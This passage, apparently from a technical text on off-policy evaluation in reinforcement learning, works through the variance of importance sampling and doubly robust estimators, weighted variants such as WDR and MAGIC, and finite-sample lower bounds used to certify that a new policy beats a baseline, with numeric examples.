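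This bias makes a good target policy look closer to the baseline than it is, which is only a nuisance, but it makes a bad one look better than it is, which is a safety problem. If B succeeds only 30% of the time, the behaviour policy is worth 0.48 and the target policy 0.34, but with ten episodes the expected WIS estimate is 0.39. If the baseline is the behaviour policy's own value, the bias reduces the margin by which the bad policy should fail, so a smaller random error is enough for it to pass. If the baseline is lower, for example because the logs came from a trial of a policy better than the one in general use, the bias alone can lift a bad policy's estimate above it. Thomas therefore has users decide, before choosing a WIS-based method, whether they would accept what is really a lower bound on the value of the best behaviour policy.

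A second difficulty matters more for exact bounds, most of which need one independent number per trajectory. IS and PDIS supply these. WIS doesn't, because every trajectory's contribution depends on all the other weights through the denominator. Provided the behaviour policy gives support to the target policy, the four compare as follows:

| Estimator | Unbiased | Converges to the true value | One independent number per trajectory |
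|---|---|---|---|
| IS | yes | yes | yes |
| PDIS, plain or normalised | yes | yes | yes |
| WIS | no | yes | no |
| Per-step WIS | no | yes | no |

Thomas accordingly uses normalised PDIS for exact bounds and per-step WIS for approximate ones.

### Effective sample size

The effective sample size puts the loss from reweighting into a single number. Metelli, Faccio and colleagues (2018), in *Policy Optimization via Importance Sampling*, define it as the number of samples from the target policy itself whose plain average would be about as precise as WIS on the $n$ logged ones. The usual formula is

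$$\text{effective sample size}=\frac{n}{\mathbb{E}_b[w^2]} .$$

In the small example, the mean squared weight is 0.9 × 0.222² + 0.1 × 8² ≈ 6.44, so the effective sample size is about 16% of $n$, or 155 for 1,000 episodes.

The formula is approximate because it ignores the rewards and uses only the weights. For WIS, its value of 155 is close to the 164 that a direct calculation gives. For ordinary IS, the true equivalent is the 55 found above, so a team that quotes 155 for an IS estimate overstates its precision. Metelli and colleagues prove a bound for IS. If no return exceeds $R_{\max}$ in absolute value, the standard error is at most $R_{\max}$ divided by the square root of the formula's effective sample size. In the example, this bound is 0.080 and the actual standard error is 0.064.

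### Longer episodes

If each episode instead consists of ten such decisions and its return is the number of successes, the behaviour policy has a value of 5.2 and the target policy has a value of 6.6.

A trajectory with B at every step now has a weight of 8¹⁰, about 1.1 billion. The target policy would produce this trajectory in about one of every nine episodes, but the behaviour policy produces it in one of every ten billion. The mean squared weight is 6.44¹⁰, or about 120 million, so the team would need about 120 million trajectories to reach an effective sample size of one. The IS estimate from a single trajectory has a standard deviation of about 79,000. PDIS cuts the variance by a factor of 50, but the standard deviation is still 11,000, while the value being estimated is only 6.6.

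A team with 1,000 of these trajectories will rarely see such large numbers. About 97% of the target policy's episodes contain six or more uses of B, but only one logged episode in 6,800 does, so most logs of this size contain none. The average weight in a typical log is therefore about 0.03 instead of 1, and the IS estimate is too low by a similar factor. About one log in 110 has a trajectory with seven or more uses of B, whose weight is at least 23,000. In those logs the estimate usually exceeds 100 successes, although the maximum possible is ten.

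In an extreme case on Thomas's grid, one trajectory made up about half of the target policy's behaviour but had a probability of 1.4 × 10⁻⁴⁷ under the behaviour policy. The WIS, per-step WIS and PDIS estimates started near 0.90, the behaviour policy's value, and after 4 million trajectories had moved little towards the target policy's true value of 0.97. Anyone looking only at how stable the estimates were would have thought they had converged.

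Theoretical results show that this problem is not limited to particular examples. *Breaking the Curse of Horizon* (2018) gives a case where the variance of the weight is $A^{T+1}-1$, for a constant $A$ that depends on how far apart the policies are, and shows that WIS does not remove the exponential growth. According to *Using Options and Covariance Testing for Long Horizon Off-Policy Policy Evaluation* (2017), reducing the mean squared error of WIS by even a constant factor can require on the order of $2^T$ trajectories, and the error of PDIS can also grow that fast. *Understanding the Curse of Horizon in Off-Policy Evaluation via Conditional Importance Sampling* (2019) proves that under mild assumptions the variance of IS always grows exponentially with the horizon, but the variance of PDIS grows at least exponentially under some conditions and at most polynomially under others.

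### How far apart the policies can be

The mean squared weight measures the distance between the two policies. It is the exponential of a quantity called the Rényi divergence of order 2. For a target distribution $P$ and a behaviour distribution $Q$, with probabilities $p$ and $q$, the general definition is

$$D_\alpha(P\,\|\,Q)=\frac{1}{\alpha-1}\log\sum_x q(x)\left(\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\right)^{\alpha},\qquad d_\alpha=e^{D_\alpha}.$$

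At $\alpha=2$ the sum is the mean squared weight, so $d_2=\mathbb{E}_b[w^2]$. Because the weights average 1, their variance is $d_2-1$. (The mean of $w^\alpha$ is $d_\alpha^{\alpha-1}$. Metelli and colleagues write it as $d_\alpha$ for every $\alpha$, which is right at $\alpha=2$ but not in general.) As $\alpha$ goes to infinity, $d_\alpha$ becomes the largest possible weight, which is 8 for one decision in the example.

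The divergence of ten independent, identical decisions is ten times that of one, so $d_2$ is raised to the tenth power. When the policies depend on the situation, Metelli and colleagues bound the trajectory's $d_2$ from above by the $d_2$ of the worst situation, raised to the power of the number of steps. They call this bound extremely conservative, since a real trajectory is seldom in the worst situation at every step.

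A small policy change is therefore far easier to evaluate than a large one. In the example, the behaviour policy picks B 10% of the time. If the target policy picks B with probability $p$, the mean squared weight of one decision is $1+(p-0.1)^2/0.09$.

| Target policy's probability of B | $d_2$, 1 decision | $d_2$, 10 decisions | $d_2$, 100 decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.11 | 2.9 | 38,000 |
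| 30% | 1.44 | 40 | 9 × 10¹⁵ |
| 80% | 6.44 | 120 million | 8 × 10⁸⁰ |

The move from 10% to 20% leaves an effective sample size of about 35% of $n$ over ten decisions, which is ample, but most logs are too small to evaluate even this modest change over a hundred decisions.

In PDIS, the reward at step $t$ enters with a mean square proportional to $(\gamma^2 d_2)^{t-1}$, where $d_2$ is computed for one decision. Discounting makes this shrink with $t$ only if $\gamma^2 d_2$ is below 1. In the same example, with a discount factor of 0.9, $d_2$ has to be under 1.23, so the target policy could pick B up to about 24% of the time. For the original target policy, the discount factor would have to be below 0.39, and rewards after the third step would count for almost nothing.

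Overlap between the two policies matters more than randomness in the behaviour policy. Two of Thomas's grid policies were nearly deterministic, and all the estimators did well when he used data from the first to evaluate the second, because both favoured the same actions. They did much worse when he used data from the second to evaluate the first. The first policy was slightly less deterministic, so whenever the second took one of its rare actions, that action received a large importance weight.

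### Continuous actions and infinite variance

If the action is a number, such as a dose, a policy often draws it from a normal distribution. The ratio of two normal densities can be unbounded, and the variance of the weights may then be infinite even for a single decision.

Let the behaviour policy have mean $\mu_b$ and variance $\sigma_b^2$, and the target policy $\mu_\pi$ and $\sigma_\pi^2$. The mean squared weight is the integral of $p^2/q$, and up to a constant the integrand is

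$$\exp\left(-\frac{(x-\mu_\pi)^2}{\sigma_\pi^2}+\frac{(x-\mu_b)^2}{2\sigma_b^2}\right).$$

Far from the means, the $x^2$ terms dominate. Their combined coefficient is $-1/\sigma_\pi^2+1/(2\sigma_b^2)$, and the integral is finite only if this is negative, which means

$$\sigma_\pi^2<2\sigma_b^2 .$$

At equality the $x^2$ terms cancel and the integral still diverges. The integral is therefore finite only if the target policy's variance is less than twice the behaviour policy's, which means its standard deviation must be less than 1.41 times as large.

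Metelli and colleagues omit the squares in their main text and write this condition as $\sigma_P<2\sigma_Q$. In their appendix, they show that the mean of $w^\alpha$ exists for a wider target distribution only if $\alpha<\sigma_P^2/(\sigma_P^2-\sigma_Q^2)$, and setting $\alpha=2$ gives $\sigma_P^2<2\sigma_Q^2$. Anyone who checks the condition as printed in the main text would accept a target policy with 1.5 times the behaviour policy's standard deviation, even though its weights have infinite variance.

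IS remains unbiased even when its variance is infinite, and the average still converges eventually. But any standard error the team computes from the logs will be finite and meaningless, because the true standard error is infinite.

Weights with finite variance can still vary too much to be useful. If the two standard deviations are equal, $d_2$ is $\exp\big((\mu_\pi-\mu_b)^2/\sigma^2\big)$. For a single decision, this is 2.7 when the means differ by one standard deviation and 55 when they differ by two. The weights also have no upper limit in these cases, which rules out exact bounds that need one. If the target policy is narrower than the behaviour policy, the weights have a maximum. It is about 5 when the target has 0.8 times the behaviour policy's standard deviation and its mean is shifted by one behaviour standard deviation. Where the team can choose, logging with a wide distribution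 and deploying a narrower one avoids both infinite variance and unbounded weights.

### Reading the weights of a real log

Before trusting an estimate, the team should look at the weights themselves. Three figures are worth computing:

- **The largest weight**, both in the log and as the two policies would allow. In the one-decision example both are 8. With ten decisions, the largest in a typical log of 1,000 is about 18, while the largest possible is 1.1 billion.
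- **The estimated effective sample size**, $(\sum w_i)^2/\sum w_i^2$. For the typical 1,000 one-decision episodes, this is 155.
- **The share of the estimate that comes from the few trajectories with the largest weighted returns.** Among those same 1,000 episodes, the top ten supply 12% of the total. In the ten-decision log, one or two trajectories usually hold around three-quarters of all the weight or more.

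The effective sample size can be misleading because it is calculated only from the weights observed in the log. The estimate can never fall below 1, even though the true figure for 1,000 ten-decision trajectories is about 0.000008. In a typical log of that kind, the estimate is 2 or 3, which is low enough to signal a problem. In about a fifth of such logs, however, every trajectory uses B fewer than five times. The weights are then all small and fairly similar, so the estimate rises to about 15 even though the log contains less of the data needed to evaluate the new policy.

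We can detect this case from the average weight, which would be under 0.01 instead of near 1. A low average can also indicate missing support, which we can check by comparing the two policies' action probabilities.

A better safeguard is to estimate $d_2$ from the policies instead of the sampled weights. Metelli and colleagues compute $d_2$ for the action probabilities in each logged situation, multiply these values along each trajectory, and average the products over trajectories. In the ten-decision example, where the probabilities are the same in every situation, this gives the correct 120 million from any log, including the misleading ones. In general the result is only an estimate, because the target policy may visit different situations from those in the log.

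If a few trajectories dominate, the team can recompute the estimate without the one with the largest weight to see how much the estimate depends on it. This is only a diagnostic, because dropping a trajectory after seeing its weight biases the result. A team that caps the weights to tighten a bound likewise has to fix the cap in advance.

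## Reducing the variance with a doubly robust estimate

Much of the noise in an importance sampling estimate comes from which actions happened to be logged, regardless of their results, as in the log where 120 uses of B instead of 100 raised the estimate from 0.66 to 0.77. A team can correct for this if it has a rough idea of how well each action does. The doubly robust (DR) estimate starts from a model's prediction of the target policy's value and adds an importance-weighted average of the model's errors. Statisticians worked on the idea for incomplete data from the 1970s. According to *More Robust Doubly Robust Off-policy Evaluation*, it was applied to single-decision problems in machine learning in 2011, and Jiang and Li then extended it to sequences of decisions.

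### One decision

Let $\hat Q(s,a)$ be the model's prediction of the reward for action $a$ in situation $s$. Averaging it over the target policy's actions gives $\hat V(s)=\sum_a \pi(a\mid s)\,\hat Q(s,a)$. With $\rho=\pi(a\mid s)/b(a\mid s)$ for the importance ratio of the logged action, the DR estimate from one episode is

$$\hat V(s)+\rho\,\big(r-\hat Q(s,a)\big).$$

The model can't bias this estimate. Under the behaviour policy, the average of $\rho\,\hat Q(s,a)$ is

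$$\sum_a b(a\mid s)\,\frac{\pi(a\mid s)}{b(a\mid s)}\,\hat Q(s,a)=\hat V(s),$$

so the two model terms cancel on average and leave $\rho r$, the IS estimate. This works for any $\hat Q$, however poor, provided that the logged probabilities are right, the behaviour policy gives support, and the team fixed the model without looking at these episodes.

In the small example, a perfect model predicts 0.5 for A and 0.7 for B, so $\hat V=0.66$. The table compares the perfect model with plain IS and with a bad model that predicts 1.5 for B.

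| Logged episode | Probability | IS | DR, perfect model | DR, guess of 1.5 for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A succeeds | 45% | 0.22 | 0.77 | 1.41 |
| A fails | 45% | 0 | 0.55 | 1.19 |
| B succeeds | 7% | 8 | 3.06 | −2.70 |
| B fails | 3% | 0 | −4.94 | −10.70 |
| Mean | | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| Standard deviation | | 2.02 | 1.16 | 2.25 |
| Range | | 8 | 8 | 12.1 |

All three estimates have the right mean. The perfect model cuts the standard deviation from 2.02 to 1.16, so 1,000 logged episodes give as precise an estimate as about 166 episodes of running the target policy, up from 55. The bad model makes the estimate noisier than the IS estimate.

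DR doesn't reduce the range of the estimates. A success and a failure of B differ by 1 in reward, so with a weight of 8 their estimates differ by 8, whatever the model predicts. DR therefore helps only if the lower bound uses the variance of the estimates, not just their range. Hoeffding's inequality, for example, uses only the range, and gives a margin of error of about 0.31 at 1,000 episodes and δ = 5%, with or without the perfect model. The DR estimates can also be negative, so a bound that needs non-negative numbers requires shifting them first.

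A perfect model removes the error caused by chance variation in how often B comes up, but not in how often B succeeds. If B comes up 120 times and succeeds 84 times, the prediction errors for B sum to zero and the DR estimate is 0.66. If B comes up 100 times but succeeds only 60 times, the DR estimate is 0.58, the same as the IS estimate.

Even a crude reward model gives most of the benefit here. Predicting 0.5 for both actions lowers the standard deviation to 1.26, and predicting 0.66 for both lowers it to 1.17. DR becomes weighted importance sampling (WIS) when the predicted reward is the same for everything and equal to the WIS estimate, which is why the two have nearly the same standard error in this example (0.037 at 1,000 episodes). Unlike WIS, DR with a prediction fixed in advance is unbiased and gives one independent number per episode, as most exact bounds require.

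### What "doubly robust" means

The estimate is called doubly robust because it converges to the right value if either the model of the action probabilities or the model of the rewards is correct. This matters most in the harder case, where the team has to estimate both. When the log records the true probabilities, the estimate is unbiased at every sample size, even if the reward model is wrong. Jiang and Li say they are interested only in the reduction in variance.

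The other half of the robustness is still of some use when the logged probabilities are wrong. Suppose again that the log gives B a probability of 10% but a fallback rule had raised it to 12%. IS tends to 0.77. DR with a perfect reward model still tends to the true value, 0.66, because the model's errors average zero under any weights. If the model predicts 0.6 for B instead of 0.7, DR tends to 0.676. The bias of 0.016 is the 20% by which the weights on B are effectively too large, times the 0.08 by which the model's error on B shifts the target policy's predicted value. Multiplying two moderate errors gives a small bias, but an exact bound allows none, so DR doesn't make a certificate valid if it relies on wrong probabilities.

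Missing support is more dangerous with DR than with IS. Suppose the behaviour policy never takes action C and the target policy takes it 10% of the time. With non-negative rewards, IS counts C as zero, so its estimate is biased low. DR uses the model's prediction for C, which no logged episode can correct, so a certification based on DR rests partly on an untested prediction. If C succeeds 40% of the time and the model predicts 90%, DR tends to 0.70, above the true value of 0.65.

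### Many decisions

For longer episodes, let $Q(s,a)$ be the average return from this step on if the next action is $a$ and the target policy makes all later choices, and let $V(s)$ be its average over the target policy's actions. The hats again mark the model's predictions. Jiang and Li noticed that per-decision importance sampling (PDIS) treats each step as a single-decision problem whose "reward" is the actual reward plus the discounted estimate for the rest of the episode. They applied the one-step DR formula at each step, working backwards from $X_{T+1}=0$:

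$$X_t=\hat V(s_t)+\rho_t\big(r_t+\gamma X_{t+1}-\hat Q(s_t,a_t)\big).$$

The estimate from the trajectory is $X_1$. Thomas and Brunskill (2016), in *Data-Efficient Off-Policy Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning*, unrolled the recursion into a form that is easier to read:

$$X_1=\hat V(s_1)+\sum_{t=1}^{T}\gamma^{t-1}w_{1:t}\big(r_t+\gamma\hat V(s_{t+1})-\hat Q(s_t,a_t)\big).$$

The first term is the model's prediction at the start. Each later term takes the difference between the prediction made before a step and the reward plus the new prediction after it, and weights that difference by the product of the ratios so far. If the model is perfect and the environment has no randomness, every difference is zero, so even huge weights have no effect. If the environment is random, even a perfect model leaves some nonzero differences, which the weights can magnify.

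Jiang and Li's variance theorem makes this precise. Write $\Delta=\hat Q-Q$ for the model's error, and let a subscript $t$ on an average or a variance mean that everything before step $t$ is fixed. Then

$$\begin{aligned}\operatorname{Var}_t[X_t]={}&\operatorname{Var}_t[V(s_t)]+\mathbb E_t\big[\operatorname{Var}_t[\rho_t\,\Delta(s_t,a_t)\mid s_t]\big]\\&+\mathbb E_t\big[\rho_t^2\operatorname{Var}_{t+1}[r_t]\big]+\mathbb E_t\big[\gamma^2\rho_t^2\operatorname{Var}_{t+1}[X_{t+1}]\big].\end{aligned}$$

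The terms, in order, are:

1. The variation in which situation the environment produces. The model has no effect on it.
2. The variation due to the behaviour policy's random choice of action, multiplied by the model's error. It is zero if the model is perfect. PDIS is the special case where the model predicts zero everywhere, so its "error" is the whole of $Q$.
3. The randomness of the reward itself, magnified by the squared ratio.
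4. The variance from all later steps, magnified in the same way. Since it contains the same four terms for the next step, the squared ratios multiply as the episode goes on.

The proof assumes that the reward is independent of what happens later in the episode, given the state and action. If high rewards tend to occur together with good next states, the formula underestimates the variance.

With one decision and one situation, only the second and third terms remain. The third is 1.355 in the small example, and its square root is the 1.16 in the table. The second works out as

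$$0.09\,\big(8\,\Delta_B-0.22\,\Delta_A\big)^2 ,$$

where $\Delta_A$ and $\Delta_B$ are the model's errors for the two actions. For plain IS it comes to 2.71, two-thirds of the total variance. If the prediction for A is right, DR beats IS as long as the prediction for B lies between about 0.01 and 1.39, so a model whose predictions stay between 0 and 1 can hardly do harm. An error on B matters 36 times as much as one on A, while the log has nine times as many examples of A. An ordinary regression therefore puts its effort in the wrong place. The "more robust" estimator of *More Robust Doubly Robust Off-policy Evaluation* instead fits the model to minimise the variance of the DR estimate directly.

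Because of the fourth term, DR still has high variance when episodes are long. In the version with ten decisions per episode, DR with a perfect model has a standard deviation of about 5,500 per trajectory. That is half the figure for PDIS, but the value being estimated is only 6.6.

### The limit for unbiased estimators

Could a cleverer unbiased estimator do better than 5,500? Not without further assumptions. Jiang and Li derived a Cramér–Rao bound, a standard kind of lower limit on the variance of unbiased estimators, for what they call tree-shaped problems. In these, the "situation" is the complete history of the episode, so two different histories never lead to the same situation. All reward comes at the end, without discounting, and an extra final observation $s_{T+1}$ determines it. The variance per trajectory is then at least

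$$\sum_{t=1}^{T+1}\mathbb E\big[w_{1:t-1}^2\operatorname{Var}_t[V(s_t)]\big],$$

with $w_{1:0}=1$. Unrolling the variance theorem with $\Delta=0$ gives the same sum, so DR with a perfect model attains the limit. (The ten-decision example fits the tree form if we record each success as an observation and pay the total at the end.)

The tree is the hardest case because it assumes the least about how the environment works. Jiang and Li also treat a case where different histories can lead to the same situation. The limit then contains the ratio of how often the two policies reach a given situation and action, instead of the product of all the ratios along the way. This limit is never higher than the tree's and can be far lower. But they warn against relying on such structure in evaluation, since every assumption makes the value estimate less credible. The limit also doesn't apply to biased estimators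 such as WIS, which can have a lower error in small samples.

"Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning" also proposes DR-v2, a variant for teams that know how situations follow one another but not how large the rewards are. It subtracts the model's prediction for the situation that actually came next, instead of its average prediction over all possible next situations, which removes much of the variance due to the environment. It also adds a bias of up to $\varepsilon V_{\max}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\gamma^t$, where $V_{\max}$ bounds the model's predictions and $\varepsilon$ is the largest total error in the predicted probabilities of the next situation. For 22 undiscounted steps and $\varepsilon=0.01$, that limit is 22% of $V_{\max}$, a bias large enough to prevent most certifications.

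### Fitting the model on other data

The cancellation that makes DR unbiased requires a model that doesn't depend on the episodes used to correct it. Suppose, as an extreme case, that the log describes each user in such detail that no two episodes look alike, and the team fits a model flexible enough to reproduce every logged reward. All the prediction errors are then zero, and so is the correction, which leaves the DR estimate as just the model's prediction for actions that the users never received. The estimates may also vary little between episodes, in which case a bound computed from their variance would look very tight.

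The simplest remedy is to fit the model on one part of the data and compute the estimate on the rest. The model and the target policy needn't be independent, so a team that has already set aside logs to search for a candidate policy can fit the model on those same logs instead of setting aside more, as Jiang and Li did in their safe-improvement experiment.

If the target policy comes from elsewhere, each trajectory used to fit the model leaves one fewer to average in the estimate. Jiang and Li's k-fold DR uses every trajectory for both fitting and estimation. It divides the data into $k$ parts, estimates the value on each part with a model fitted on the others, and averages the $k$ results. Each result is unbiased, so the average is too.

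This works for a point estimate but breaks the independence that an exact bound needs. With two folds, a trajectory in the first fold contributes its own number and also helps fit the model used to compute every number in the second, so the team can't apply Hoeffding's inequality to all $n$ numbers as if they were independent. It can get a valid bound by computing a separate one for each fold at a failure rate of δ/2 and averaging the two. With equal folds, Hoeffding's inequality and δ = 5%, the estimate is steadier, but the margin of error is 11% wider than if the team had fitted the model on one half and computed a single bound on the other.

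The dependence matters less for approximate bounds. *Double Reinforcement Learning for Efficient Off-Policy Evaluation in Markov Decision Processes* (Kallus and Uehara, 2019) shows that DR with fitted models can reach the lowest possible large-sample variance. The team can split the sample, if the models improve fast enough with more data, or skip splitting and restrict how complex the models can be.

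In Thomas and Brunskill's simulations, using all the data for both the model and the estimate gave lower errors than splitting it in half. They recommend this in practice, while acknowledging that it invalidates their theoretical guarantees. Their aim was the lowest mean squared error, but the recommendation is a poor one for a certificate because the team needs the guarantee.

### How accurate DR is in experiments

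Jiang and Li tested DR as a point estimate on three problems. On the first two, they computed a good policy from training data and mixed it with the random logging policy in four proportions, so that some target policies were closer to the logging policy than others. They averaged errors over about 4,000 runs.

DR at its best split had a lower error on Mountain Car than per-decision IS and per-step WIS using all the data, for all four target policies. Episodes lasted up to 100 steps, and there were 5,000 trajectories for evaluation. Even with a constant prediction for each step, regardless of situation and action, DR beat both most of the time. Mountain Car suits DR because its dynamics are deterministic and the choice of actions is almost the only source of randomness. Jiang and Li also cropped estimates that fell outside the possible range of values, so the published errors understate the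 error of the raw estimates.

Sailing is a harder test because a random wind blows across its 10 × 10 grid. With 2,500 trajectories, WIS did as well as DR for two of the four target policies. For a third, two-fold DR did best, followed by DR with a 3:2 split, which clearly beat all the remaining methods, including the model on its own.

The third problem used records of emails to potential donors from the 1998 KDD Cup, a data-mining competition. Nobody knows the true value of a new mailing policy, so Jiang and Li fitted a simulator to the records and treated it as the truth. Episodes had 22 steps and 12 possible actions. DR-v2 with two folds was the most accurate method throughout. It beat WIS when the target policy was far from the logging policy, and it beat the model alone when the two policies were close. But this setting favoured DR-v2, because the model learned the transitions by the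 same method used to build the simulator, and only its reward predictions were deliberately crude.

### Weighted DR and MAGIC

Thomas and Brunskill accept some bias to reduce variance. Their weighted doubly robust (WDR) estimate divides the weights at each step by their sum over all trajectories, as per-step WIS does. It converges to the true value under mild conditions, such as support and a limit on the weights.

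They also write that, with a single trajectory, WDR is an unbiased estimate of the behaviour policy's value. This is true of WIS, but under their formula it is true of WDR only in special cases. For one decision and one episode, WDR's expected value is the behaviour policy's value plus the difference that the model predicts between the two policies. A perfect model therefore makes WDR right on average even with a single episode, but a bad one can make it much worse than WIS. Suppose B now succeeds only 30% of the time, but the team's model, fitted on older data, still predicts 70%. The behaviour policy is worth 0.48 and the target policy 0.34. With one episode, WDR averages 0.62, which is higher than either policy's value. With ten, it averages 0.44 and WIS averages 0.39. Unweighted DR with the same outdated model averages 0.34 at any sample size.

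In their simulations, which averaged 128 trials each, WDR never did worse than the other methods that use importance weights. It was not always better than the model alone. Two small test problems show both extremes:

- In ModelFail, the model can't tell the situations apart and rates every policy as equally good. In reality the logging policy mostly earns a reward of +1 and the target policy mostly −1. WDR's error was orders of magnitude below the model's and about one order below DR's.
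- In ModelWin, the model quickly becomes correct, but random transitions over 20 steps leave prediction errors that large weights magnify. The model's error was about an order of magnitude below WDR's.

On a 4 × 4 grid with deterministic rules, DR and WDR gave the same estimates as the model when they used all the data twice and the model had the correct episode length of 100 steps. When Thomas and Brunskill changed the model's episode length to 101 steps, WDR's error for one pair of policies was at most a tenth of any other method's. The one-step error was enough to make the model inaccurate, and the model's output would not have revealed the problem.

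MAGIC, short for "model and guided importance sampling combining", is designed to match the better of the model and WDR automatically. It computes a series of estimates, ranging from the model alone to WDR, each of which uses importance weights for the first few steps and the model for the remainder. It then takes the weighted average of these estimates with the smallest estimated squared bias plus variance. It estimates the variances from the data, and each estimate's bias as its distance outside a confidence interval around WDR. An estimate inside the interval is counted as unbiased.

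In the experiments, MAGIC usually matched or beat the better of WDR and the model, and it beat both on a problem where the model was wrong only in the early part of each episode. It converges to the true value if the series includes WDR and the usual support and weight conditions hold. With few trajectories, however, the interval around WDR is wide, so a badly biased model's estimate can fall inside it and receive most of the weight. Thomas and Brunskill deliberately made MAGIC rely most on the model when there is least data to check it, because variance causes most of the error in small samples.

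Like WIS, both methods are biased at finite sample sizes and don't supply one independent number per trajectory, so they lack what an exact bound needs. Thomas and Brunskill argue that exact bounds often require an impractical amount of data, so people use approximate ones anyway, and those don't strictly need an unbiased estimate. That is reasonable for WDR with a large sample, but the example with the outdated success rate shows the risk when the log is small and the model is doubtful.

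### Using the structure of the problem

Kallus and Uehara derive a lower limit on the mean squared error, in large samples, of estimators that don't assume a particular formula for the environment. This limit generally grows exponentially with the length of the episode. If the team assumes the Markov property, which means that the recorded situation contains everything from the past that matters for the future, the growth is generally polynomial. Ordinary DR can't benefit from this assumption because it still multiplies the ratios of all earlier actions.

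Double reinforcement learning replaces the product $w_{1:t}$ with a marginal ratio, which is how often the target policy is in situation $s$ and takes action $a$ at step $t$, divided by how often the behaviour policy does. In the ten-decision example, earlier choices don't affect later ones, so the marginal ratio at every step is either 8 or 0.22. With a perfect model, the standard deviation per trajectory falls from about 5,500 to 3.7. A thousand trajectories would then give a standard error of about 0.12 on a value of 6.6, whereas ordinary DR would be too noisy to be useful.

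In the example, the team knows these ratios exactly. In most problems, it would have to estimate how often each policy reaches each situation, even if it knew every action probability. The estimate can then be biased, and it is doubly robust only in the original, large-sample sense, meaning that it converges to the true value if either the value model or the ratios are right. Kallus and Uehara show that it reaches the lowest possible error if the errors in both the model and the ratios shrink at a "fourth-root" rate, at which 16 times the data halves the error. This rate is slow enough for flexible machine-learning models to achieve, and it suffices because the bias depends on the product of the two errors, as in the example of the fallback rule. The Markov assumption can also fail without any sign in the estimate. It fails in ModelFail because the logged observations don't show which situation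 the first action led to.

Later work applies the same approach to other settings. *Doubly Robust Estimation with Stabilized Weights for Binary Proximal Outcomes* (2025) covers micro-randomised trials, which randomise each participant's treatment many times. Its estimator reaches the efficiency limit if the treatment and outcome models are both correct. *Off-Policy Evaluation with Strategic Agents via Local Disclosure* (2026) covers people who change their own characteristics in response to the policy. Such changes would otherwise break the assumption that the future resembles the logs. Its estimator converges if either the outcome model is correct or the logs give support. These are large-sample results, so any lower bound based on them is approximate.

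## Lower bounds that hold at any sample size

The team turns an estimate into a certificate by subtracting a margin of error that is valid for the log's sample size, however small. $X_1,\dots,X_n$ are the estimates from the individual trajectories (with ordinary IS, each is a weight times a return), $\bar X$ is their average and $s^2$ is their sample variance. Returns range from 0 to 1. All the bounds below assume independent trajectories and correct action probabilities. They differ in what else the team has to know, and in whether the margin depends on the largest possible return or on the observed returns.

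In the small example, a typical log gives a bound of 0.52 at δ = 5% once it has enough episodes to bring the margin down to 0.14. Only about half of all logs of that size would pass, so good power requires more episodes.

### Four standard inequalities

Hoeffding's inequality needs only the largest possible value $M$ of the $X_i$, provided none can be negative. With probability at least 1 − δ,

$$V(\pi)\ \ge\ \bar X-M\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}} .$$

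Here $M$ is 8, so the margin shrinks to 0.14 at about 4,890 episodes, whether or not the DR model is perfect. In long episodes $M$ is a product of many ratios, and the margin grows with $M$ even if no logged trajectory has a weight close to it.

Maurer and Pontil's empirical Bernstein inequality of 2009 also uses the sample variance:

$$V(\pi)\ \ge\ \bar X-\sqrt{\frac{2s^2\ln(2/\delta)}{n}}-\frac{7M\ln(2/\delta)}{3(n-1)} .$$

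The largest value is now divided by $n$ instead of $\sqrt n$, so the variance term dominates in a long enough log. At 1,000 episodes the variance term is 0.173 and the range term is 0.069. The lower bound from a typical log reaches the baseline at about 2,410 episodes with IS and 1,310 with a perfect DR model, because DR's lower variance tightens this bound.

Anderson's bound dispenses with $M$. Sort the estimates as $z_1\le\dots\le z_n$, set $z_0=0$, and let $\eta=\sqrt{\ln(2/\delta)/(2n)}$. Then

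$$V(\pi)\ \ge\ z_n-\sum_{i=0}^{n-1}(z_{i+1}-z_i)\,\min\Big\{1,\ \frac in+\eta\Big\} .$$

The formula amounts to setting the largest values, a fraction $\eta$ of the sample, to zero and taking the average. For 1,000 episodes that fraction is 4.3%, so 43 of B's 70 successes are set to zero and the bound is 0.32. Dropping $M$ doesn't help in the small example, because the largest possible value occurs often. The example needs about 6,020 episodes.

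The first two are useless for IS if the weights have no upper limit. Anderson's bound still works then, but only for logs from a single behaviour policy. Metelli and colleagues wanted a bound for normally distributed actions, where the largest weight may not exist. They used Cantelli's inequality, a one-sided relative of Chebyshev's, together with their limit on the variance of IS:

$$V(\pi)\ \ge\ \bar X-R_{\max}\sqrt{\frac{(1-\delta)\,d_2}{\delta\,n}} .$$

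This bound requires only that the mean squared weight $d_2$ be finite. If the behaviour policy draws a dose from a normal distribution and the target policy shifts the mean by one standard deviation, reaching a margin of 0.14 takes about 2,630 episodes. The small example has $d_2=6.44$ and needs 6,250 episodes for the same margin.

The drawback of this bound is that its margin grows faster than Hoeffding's as δ shrinks. It contains $1/\delta$, while Hoeffding's contains only the logarithm of $1/\delta$, so at δ = 1% the small example needs 32,600 episodes by this bound and 7,520 by Hoeffding's. The team also has to know $d_2$ or an upper limit on it. If the team substitutes an estimate from the log, the bound becomes approximate.

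| Bound | What the team must know | What drives the width | Episodes, IS | Episodes, perfect DR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding | Largest possible estimate | The same | 4,890 | 4,890 |
| Empirical Bernstein | Largest possible estimate | Sample variance, then the largest possible estimate | 2,410 | 1,310 |
| Anderson | Lowest possible estimate | Largest estimates in the log | 6,020 | 6,020 |
| Metelli and colleagues | Mean squared weight, largest return | Mean squared weight | 6,250 | not applicable |

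For comparison, Student's t-test, which is approximate, would need about 560 with IS.

### Capping the largest weighted returns

Thomas and colleagues combined the tightness of empirical Bernstein with Anderson's indifference to $M$. They fix a cap $c$ and replace each weighted return by $Y_i=\min\{X_i,c\}$. Since $Y_i$ never exceeds $X_i$ on any trajectory, its mean can't exceed the mean of $X_i$, which in turn is at most $V(\pi)$. A lower bound on the mean of the capped returns is therefore a lower bound on the policy's value. The capped returns lie between 0 and $c$, so the empirical Bernstein inequality applies with $c$ in place of $M$:

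$$V(\pi)\ \ge\ \bar Y-s_Y\sqrt{\frac{2\ln(2/\delta)}{n}}-\frac{7c\ln(2/\delta)}{3(n-1)} .$$

This bound uses a single cap for all trajectories. Their Theorem 1 allows a different cap $c_i$ for each trajectory and weights each trajectory in proportion to $1/c_i$, which suits logs from several behaviour policies. The trajectories must be independent but can follow different distributions.

A high cap widens the margin and a low one throws away part of the average. The theorem requires a cap fixed without reference to the returns it will be applied to, so Thomas and colleagues choose it on separate data:

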